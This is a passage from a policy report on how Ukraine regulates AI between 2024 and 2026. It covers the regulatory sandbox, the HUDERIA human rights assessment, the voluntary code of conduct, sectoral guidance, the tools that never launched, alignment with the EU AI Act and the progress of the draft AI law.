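4liberty.eu's *AI Regulation*, an undated comparison from a network of liberal think tanks, objects more sharply to the AI Act. It argues that the Act's stricter requirements take money, staff and time that small companies may not have, which could leave them at a disadvantage to large ones. It adds that most developers of large language models prefer the United States or China, where the limits are looser, but offers no evidence that the rules are the reason. Investment and access to computing power could also explain their preference.

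The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine had already answered the point about cost in the white paper. It said its tools would reduce companies' legal bills and small firms would get some preference for places in the regulatory sandbox. These measures help more with the cost of finding out what the law requires than with the cost of complying. For example, a ten-person company could learn from free legal advice that it must document its training data, but it would still need an employee to do that work.

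The 4liberty.eu comparison also found Ukraine's approach "somewhat similar" to the American one until Ukraine starts to adopt the EU's rules. Both rely on voluntary standards, and according to the comparison, American industry increasingly treats one such standard, a federal agency's risk management framework, as the norm. This partly supports the ministry's hope that companies will follow rules nobody can enforce. Ukrainian companies also have a reason to prepare that American ones lack, because their government has told them which law is coming.

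Vitek, an undergraduate at Purdue University in the United States, mostly described the paper but made two useful observations. One was that the state's limited resources make the first stage depend on private companies' willingness to take part. The ministry agreed that resources were limited and expected companies to join for the sake of their reputations. It also thought that using the tools could help companies satisfy foreign partners and donors who ask for proof of responsible conduct. These incentives are strongest for companies with foreign partners and much weaker for a little-known firm that supplies credit-scoring software to Ukrainian lenders.

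Vitek also suggested that growing EU support for lighter AI rules might make it easier for Ukraine to align with the EU. Lighter rules would take less work to adopt, but Ukrainian drafters would have to wait for the EU to settle them, which the ministry's gradual plan allows.

In a January 2026 column summarised by European Pravda, Stanislav Yukhymenko wrote about the "homework" Ukraine still had to do on AI oversight. According to the summary, Ukraine's AI market was estimated at nearly $420 million in 2025, and the country had more than 6,100 AI specialists. There were about 5,200 in January 2024, according to the earlier study of the sector. If the two counts are comparable, the workforce grew by at least 17% while the voluntary approach was in place. This is consistent with Fedorov's claim that a soft approach supports growth, but AI was also growing quickly in many countries with quite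 different rules.

### Business groups and rights organisations

Organised business interest showed most clearly at an event in Kyiv on 27 November 2025 about how Ukraine should adopt AI regulation. The notice for the American Chamber of Commerce in Ukraine's *AI-Regulation Adoption Model for Ukraine* (2025) lists a presentation of research by Meta and another of a study by the consultancy Civitta on how AI regulation affects competitiveness and economic growth. The notice does not name the Civitta study's funder or give either presentation's findings.

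Three of the seven listed speakers worked for Meta. The others included a government adviser on European integration, a representative of the ministry's AI centre and a board member of Diia.City United, a technology business association. No rights organisation was on the list. The event's theme was an "adaptive" model that would balance innovation, ethics and alignment with the EU, which suggests that its organisers wanted the freedom not to copy the AI Act exactly.

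The ministry's white paper had allowed some flexibility on timing but very little on content. By the time of the event, Fedorov had moved closer to the business side's position. He said in NV's *Ukraine will not mirror EU AI rules* (2025) that it would be difficult for Ukraine to regulate AI the way the EU does.

The closest thing to a response on rights is an August 2025 study by Petriv and Spesyvtseva (2025), two lawyers at the Center for Democracy and Rule of Law. The Kyiv office of Germany's Konrad Adenauer Foundation published the study, *Міжнародні підходи до розвитку ШІ та принципів відповідальності за використання* ("International Approaches to AI Development and Principles of Responsibility for Its Use"). The lawyers pointed to discrimination, threats to privacy and a lack of transparency in automated decisions. They wanted effective controls and legal liability that would encourage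 technological development instead of limiting it.

The ministry shared much of that aim. Until there was an AI law, it relied mainly on the data protection law, which may not help someone harmed by an AI system if the harm has little to do with personal data. For example, a person might lose money after following a chatbot's false advice.

The Center for Democracy and Rule of Law was also one of the two organisations that had provisionally agreed to check users' complaints for the ministry's planned scheme with the large AI platforms. The role would give its lawyers direct knowledge of how AI harms people in Ukraine, but it would also make the organisation a partner in a policy it might need to criticise.

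## What was carried out, July 2024 to December 2026

By December 2026, Ukraine had a working regulatory sandbox, a code of conduct with 14 signatories, and guidance for about a dozen fields. Three of the white paper's other tools seem never to have started, and the law was still an unfinished draft.

### The sandbox's first year

The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine runs the sandbox with the Ukrainian Startup Fund and accepts both AI and blockchain products. The sandbox opened around June 2025, judging by the ministry's anniversary notice of 4 June 2026, *One year of the AI and blockchain Sandbox*, which doesn't give the exact opening day.

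Each admitted company receives a free audit. The ministry picks a team of private-sector specialists to suit the product, and they sign non-disclosure agreements. The legal part can cover data protection, intellectual property, compliance with the EU AI Act and effects on human rights. Technical experts examine the data, the model and its security, and business experts review the plan for reaching customers. The company then receives recommendations and faces no penalty for what the experts find.

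In the anniversary notice, the ministry counted "more than 80" applications. About ten days later it reported 90, according to dev.ua's *In 2026, the Ministry of Digital Affairs plans to develop a law*. The counts are compatible, and a few applications may have arrived in between. Ninety is the better figure to use, though some of those applications may have been for blockchain products.

According to both accounts, 15 companies went through the audit, and dev.ua adds that 23 experts took part. About one company was audited for every six applications, but the true acceptance rate may be higher because some applicants may have been waiting for a second round.

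The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine said that participants had improved their products, processes and strategies on the experts' advice, but gave no examples. It did not say how many of the 15 products had a medium or high impact on human rights, the group that the white paper had promised to favour. It listed sectors, including healthcare, government technology and defence, but a product's sector does not show its impact, since a healthcare product could be an appointment calendar or a system that diagnoses cancer.

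The sandbox was also supposed to build the skills of a future regulator. Private experts bound by confidentiality do most of the auditing, so much of the experience stays with them. However, the ministry said the results were helping to shape the law. In October 2025 the ministry was still asking European officials for help developing the sandbox and its regulatory institutions.

The larger limit is the sandbox's capacity. Ukraine has more than 240 AI companies, and at 15 a year the sandbox would need at least 16 years to admit each of them once.

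### How HUDERIA works

The human rights part of the audit uses HUDERIA, which the Council of Europe's AI committee adopted in November 2024, five months after the white paper came out. The invented Lviv start-up and its program for ranking job applicants can illustrate HUDERIA's four main steps.

1. **Analysis of context.** The company describes what the system is for, what data it learned from, who will use it and whom it could affect. It looks for risk factors and asks whether AI is a suitable solution at all. The start-up might notice that it trained its program on past hiring decisions, which may have favoured men.
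2. **Stakeholder engagement.** The company works out which groups the system could affect and consults them. Displaced people might point out that the war left gaps in their work histories, and that the program marks them down for it.
3. **Risk and impact assessment.** The company judges each possible harm by how serious it is, how many people it would reach, how hard it would be to reverse and how likely it is. A wrongly rejected applicant can apply elsewhere. If many employers use the same program, the same person may lose every application.
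4. **Mitigation plan.** The company first tries to avoid each harm, then to reduce what it cannot avoid, and provides a remedy for people it harms anyway. The start-up could stop the program from counting gaps in employment, and have a person review every rejection.

The company repeats the process when the system or its use changes. The result is more useful than the white paper's rating of low, medium or high, because the company learns what to fix. But the method has no legal force, and passing it does not prove compliance with the AI Act. The sandbox's experts assess compliance separately.

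The Council of Europe's *Ukraine Sandbox for AI and Blockchain Startups* describes the work as the first large-scale national application of HUDERIA. "Large-scale" overstates the size of a programme that audited 15 products in its first year. The ministry has not said how many of those products received the human rights assessment, and the number could be well below 15 because the ministry tailors each audit to the company.

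The Council of Europe leads the project, with the Ukrainian ministry and its Moldovan counterpart as partners. The project is meant to produce simplified assessment tools, document templates and a prototype that uses AI to help with the evaluation. These would be more useful to most companies than the audits, since a ten-person firm outside the sandbox is unlikely to be able to carry out the full method alone. The ministry has also held a series of HUDERIA workshops.

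### The code of conduct

The Voluntary Code of Conduct on the Ethical and Responsible Use of AI dates from December 2024. A year later, the ministry reported 14 signatories in its entry in the OECD database. In June 2026 it said that 14 companies, including Grammarly, MacPaw, SoftServe and the ride-hailing firm Uklon, had founded Ukraine's first organisation for the ethical use of AI. If the two groups are the same, the code gained no signatories in those six months.

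The fourteen signatories equal about 6% of the 240 AI companies. The comparison is rough, because a ride-hailing firm may not count as an AI company, and a few large signatories could have more users than a hundred small companies. The list supports the earlier concern about which companies volunteer, since Grammarly and SoftServe have foreign customers and reputations to protect.

The code provides for more monitoring than the white paper does. According to Kozhukhar and Petrenko, signatories commit to setting up risk management systems and reporting on how they follow the code. It is not clear who checks the reports, or whether a company that ignored the code would face any consequences.

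### Guidance

The ministry made the most progress on guidance, which takes few resources to produce and needs nobody's consent. By December 2025 it had issued documents for AI developers, universities, schools, civil servants, the media, advertisers and people who work with intellectual property. It was still preparing guidance for lawyers, courts and human resources staff, and by March 2026 Kozhukhar and Petrenko listed legal professionals among the groups covered. In June the ministry counted 11 sets of recommendations.

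On 18 September 2026 it added advice on using AI safely for psychological support. It has also issued rules of thumb for researchers, which the Cabinet of Ministers announced under a headline that AI will never be a co-author. A second edition of its dictionary of AI terms, also from 2026, is machine-readable and is meant to reconcile the terms lawyers and developers use. This is useful preparation for a law, since the two groups can mean different things by a word such as "provider".

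The notable delay was in guidance on human resources. Automated hiring was one of the white paper's examples of dangerous bias, but 18 months later employers still had no guidance on it.

All of this is soft law, as the law firm CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Ukraine* notes. Public bodies have also begun to write internal rules. The National Defence University adopted some in August 2025, and the Supreme Court's administrative office adopted some for its staff that December. The Verkhovna Rada Research Service's *Parliamentary Study on the Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2026) cites both and concludes that such rules cannot fully replace a law because they bind only the institution that adopts them.

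### The tools that did not appear

There is no sign that the ministry launched voluntary labelling, the legal advisory platform or the trusted-flagger scheme for complaints to large AI companies. In March 2026 Kozhukhar and Petrenko still said that the white paper "provides for", "anticipates" or "proposes" them. The ministry left all three out of its lists of achievements in December 2025 and June 2026. The Responsible AI Centre exists at most in part, as the ministry's AI website, where companies can find guidance and apply to the sandbox.

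The missing platform matters most for companies, because it was meant for those the sandbox had no room for, which were most applicants according to the first year's figures. Everyone else is most affected by the lack of the complaints scheme, the only voluntary tool designed for people whom an AI system had already harmed.

### How closely to copy the EU

While the tools were being developed, the minister, Fedorov, cast doubt on the law they were meant to prepare for. Asked at an NV event on 18 June 2025 how the state would regulate AI without stifling the sector, he said that Ukraine, unlike the EU, had no developed AI market that required strict regulation, and that it "definitely won't adopt European acts word for word". He said Ukraine still had time to adopt them and would take account of competition and freedom. He accepted that businesses needed some legal framework and said a coming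 AI strategy would give the details.

Ukraine's small AI industry is a weak reason for light rules. A Ukrainian bank can use foreign software to reject borrowers, and those borrowers need protection however few AI companies Ukraine has. Fedorov's point about wording is easier to defend. Before accession, Ukraine can phrase its own law as it likes if the substance matches EU law, though any difference in substance would last only until accession.

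The ministry's other work that year moved towards the EU's AI Act. Ukraine signed the Framework Convention in 2025, though the convention does not bind a state until it ratifies. A partnership to align Ukraine's approach with the AI Act began in July under EU4Digital, an EU-funded programme. Its first workshop, on 7 October, drew more than 150 people from ministries, parliament, the Ombudsman's office, business and universities, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine. At the workshop, the ministry gave 2030 as its target for legislation.

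On 24 October Ukraine attended its first meeting of the European AI Board, where EU member states coordinate how they apply the Act. The European Commission had granted Ukraine observer status after a request in March, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation's *Ukraine joins the European AI Board* (2025). Observers can take part in discussions, which gives Ukrainian drafters early notice of changes to the rules they have to copy.

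In March 2026 Ukraine received the European Commission's accession conditions for every group of negotiating chapters, according to SUD.UA's *Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine Will Have Its Own Legal Framework* (2026). Two of them concern AI. Ukraine has to align its law with the EU's and show that it has the administrative capacity to enforce the resulting law.

Taras Kachka, the deputy prime minister for European integration, explained both to parliament's digital transformation committee on 30 June. The committee's transcript includes an exchange directly relevant to Fedorov's remark. Kira Rudyk, a member of parliament, said that many Europeans now thought the AI Act too restrictive, and asked whether the Commission still expected Ukraine to match it. Kachka replied that this was a problem for Ukraine more than for the EU. He said light regulation had contributed to Ukraine's digital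 success, but a candidate country had to meet as many of the rules as possible, preferably 100%, without waiting for the EU to change them.

He saw the AI Act's main purpose as making national systems compatible with one another, so he thought Ukraine could still have its own model if it was compatible with European systems. He advised drafters to start from the principles beneath the Act, such as fundamental rights and fair competition, because those would outlast its details. This is a more careful version of what Fedorov had said. It still leaves open who decides whether Ukraine's model is compatible, and in accession talks that is the EU.

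### From a deadline to a draft

A Ukrainian government plan of 9 May 2025 required the ministry to submit an AI bill to the Cabinet in the last quarter of 2026. The National Programme for the Adaptation of Legislation, which the government approved on 1 April 2026, calls for a separate AI law, with a target date of December 2028. The two dates are consistent if officials write the bill in 2026 and parliament takes up to two more years to pass it.

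At the June committee meeting, an official whom the transcript does not name explained the later date. Parliament could adopt a law sooner, but the AI Act also requires a working institution, and Ukraine would have to create one and hire and train its staff. In 2024, the ministry had given the same reason for waiting. Two years later, the state had still not decided which body would do the job.

Passing the AI law in December 2028 would leave no time for delays in the accession timetable. Kachka called it realistic to close all the negotiating chapters in 2028 and join in 2030, and said the digital chapter was one of those Ukraine could close fastest. Ukraine cannot close that chapter until it meets the AI condition. A law passed that late would also give a new regulator perhaps a year or two of experience before the EU regulation applied directly. The AI law may not prove to be the obstacle,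 however, since Ukraine cannot close any chapter until it meets separate conditions on the rule of law and corruption.

Viktoriia Podhorna, another member of the committee, worried instead that a law written for 2028 would be out of date because AI was changing so fast. She said Ukraine should keep pace with the EU's amendments rather than copy a fixed text.

The drafting group first met in June 2026. It has more than 100 members from parliament, government, civil society and the AI field. By early September it had worked through two chapters with 15 articles, according to 24 Kanal's *Украина готовит закон об ИИ* ("Ukraine Is Preparing an AI Law"), which draws on a notice on parliament's website.

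The first chapter sets out principles, including human oversight, and a list of banned practices:

- manipulating people's minds
- exploiting weaknesses that come from age, disability or poverty
- predicting crimes from a person's profile alone
- recognising emotions at work and in education
- sorting people by sensitive traits from biometric data
- identifying people remotely in real time in public places, with exceptions for security and policing

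This follows the AI Act closely, but 24 Kanal's list leaves out the Act's bans on social scoring and on the mass collection of face images from the internet to build recognition databases. The news report may have shortened the list. If the draft also omits them, Ukraine will have to add them before it can meet the EU's condition.

The second chapter divides oversight among several bodies. The Cabinet would set policy and approve the rules for sandboxes. The ministry would publish standards and encourage codes of practice. A digital regulator would supervise general-purpose models, while existing bodies, such as the National Bank for finance, would oversee their own sectors.

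That settles part of a question left open in June, when officials planned to build a single digital regulator on the commission for electronic communications (NKEK) but had not decided whether AI would be among its tasks. The EU does not require a single regulator, but the government proposed one, which would save money and scarce staff. The power over general-purpose models may be short-lived, because inside the EU the European Commission supervises those models itself.

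The group was still working on the third chapter, which covers high-risk systems. The proposed list includes biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, hiring, justice and the handling of emergency calls. The Lviv start-up's program would therefore be classed as high-risk in Ukraine as well as in the EU.

Defence may become the largest departure from the white paper. 24 Kanal reports that the group is paying special attention to security and defence, but does not say whether the group wants to regulate military AI or word the exemption more precisely.

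No bill had been registered by early December 2026. The draft also depends on the EU's general data protection rules, which the AI Act assumes are in force. The Research Service notes that Ukraine has implemented those rules only in part. Parliament has given initial approval to a data protection bill registered in October 2022, but the bill still needs work.

The AI law was also not prominent among the priorities of O. Ferchuk, who took over the ministry from acting minister Bornyakov in the summer. Ferchuk told the parliamentary committee on 20 August that the goal for AI was to develop public services that use it and move Ukraine up the world rankings by the end of 2027. The strategy that Fedorov had promised in June 2025 was still in preparation. The energy ministry and the National Bank were testing an AI tool that could speed up the legal work by comparing Ukrainian laws with EU ones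 and drafting a table for an expert to check.

The bottom-up approach continued past its original timetable. In September Roman Kyslyi, chief AI officer at the ministry's AI centre, said in the IT Ukraine Association's *Development of the AI Ecosystem and Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) that companies would adapt to the AI Act first and legislation would follow.

### What the EU's delay changes

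In early July 2026, the EU signed a package of amendments, the digital omnibus, that postponed its own duties for high-risk AI systems. The duties for uses such as hiring moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The transparency rules for chatbots and generated content took effect on 2 August 2026, almost as planned.

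The gain for an exporter is limited. The Lviv start-up has 16 more months before its program must meet the high-risk conditions in Warsaw, but its customers may expect it to comply sooner. Vladyslav Kaprytsia (2026), a technology lawyer writing in the newspaper *Zakon i Biznes*, argues that most Ukrainian service companies face a greater risk from contracts than from regulators, because EU clients will pass their own obligations on to suppliers. He also warns that a company that sells someone else's high-risk system under its own brand takes on the provider's duties.

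The postponement gives small companies more time to spread the cost of compliance. In the column summarised by European Pravda, Yukhymenko assumed that 10–15% of Ukrainian AI companies would develop high-risk systems and estimated that compliance would cost the whole industry tens of millions of euros over three to five years. If there are 240 companies, 24 to 36 of them would develop such systems. If they bore most of a €20 million bill, each would pay more than half a million euros. The real figure depends on how much the other companies pay, but a free audit would cover little of it.

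With the postponement, a Ukrainian law adopted in December 2028 would come 12 months after the EU's main high-risk duties begin, instead of 28. Ukrainian drafters can also work from the amended dates. The accession condition has not changed, though, and Kachka expected the EU's revisions to replace some rules more than to remove them.

This section compares the plans with what was carried out. The dates for the tools come from the ministry's website, and those for the law come from the roadmap and the white paper.

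| Step | Promised | Position by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory sandbox | Launch 2025–2026 | Opened around June 2025 |
| HUDERIA adapted for Ukraine | 2024–2026 | Used in the sandbox; simplified tools planned |
| Code of conduct | 2023–2026 | Endorsed December 2024; 14 signatories |
| Sectoral guidance | 2024–2026 | 11 sets of recommendations by June 2026; more since |
| Voluntary labelling | 2023–2026 | No sign of a launch |
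| Legal advisory platform | No date | No sign of a launch |
| Trusted-flagger scheme | No date | No sign of a launch |
| Drafting of the law | From 2024 | Group first met June 2026; two chapters by September |
| Adoption of the law | After two to three years, so 2026–2027 | Not adopted; target December 2028 |
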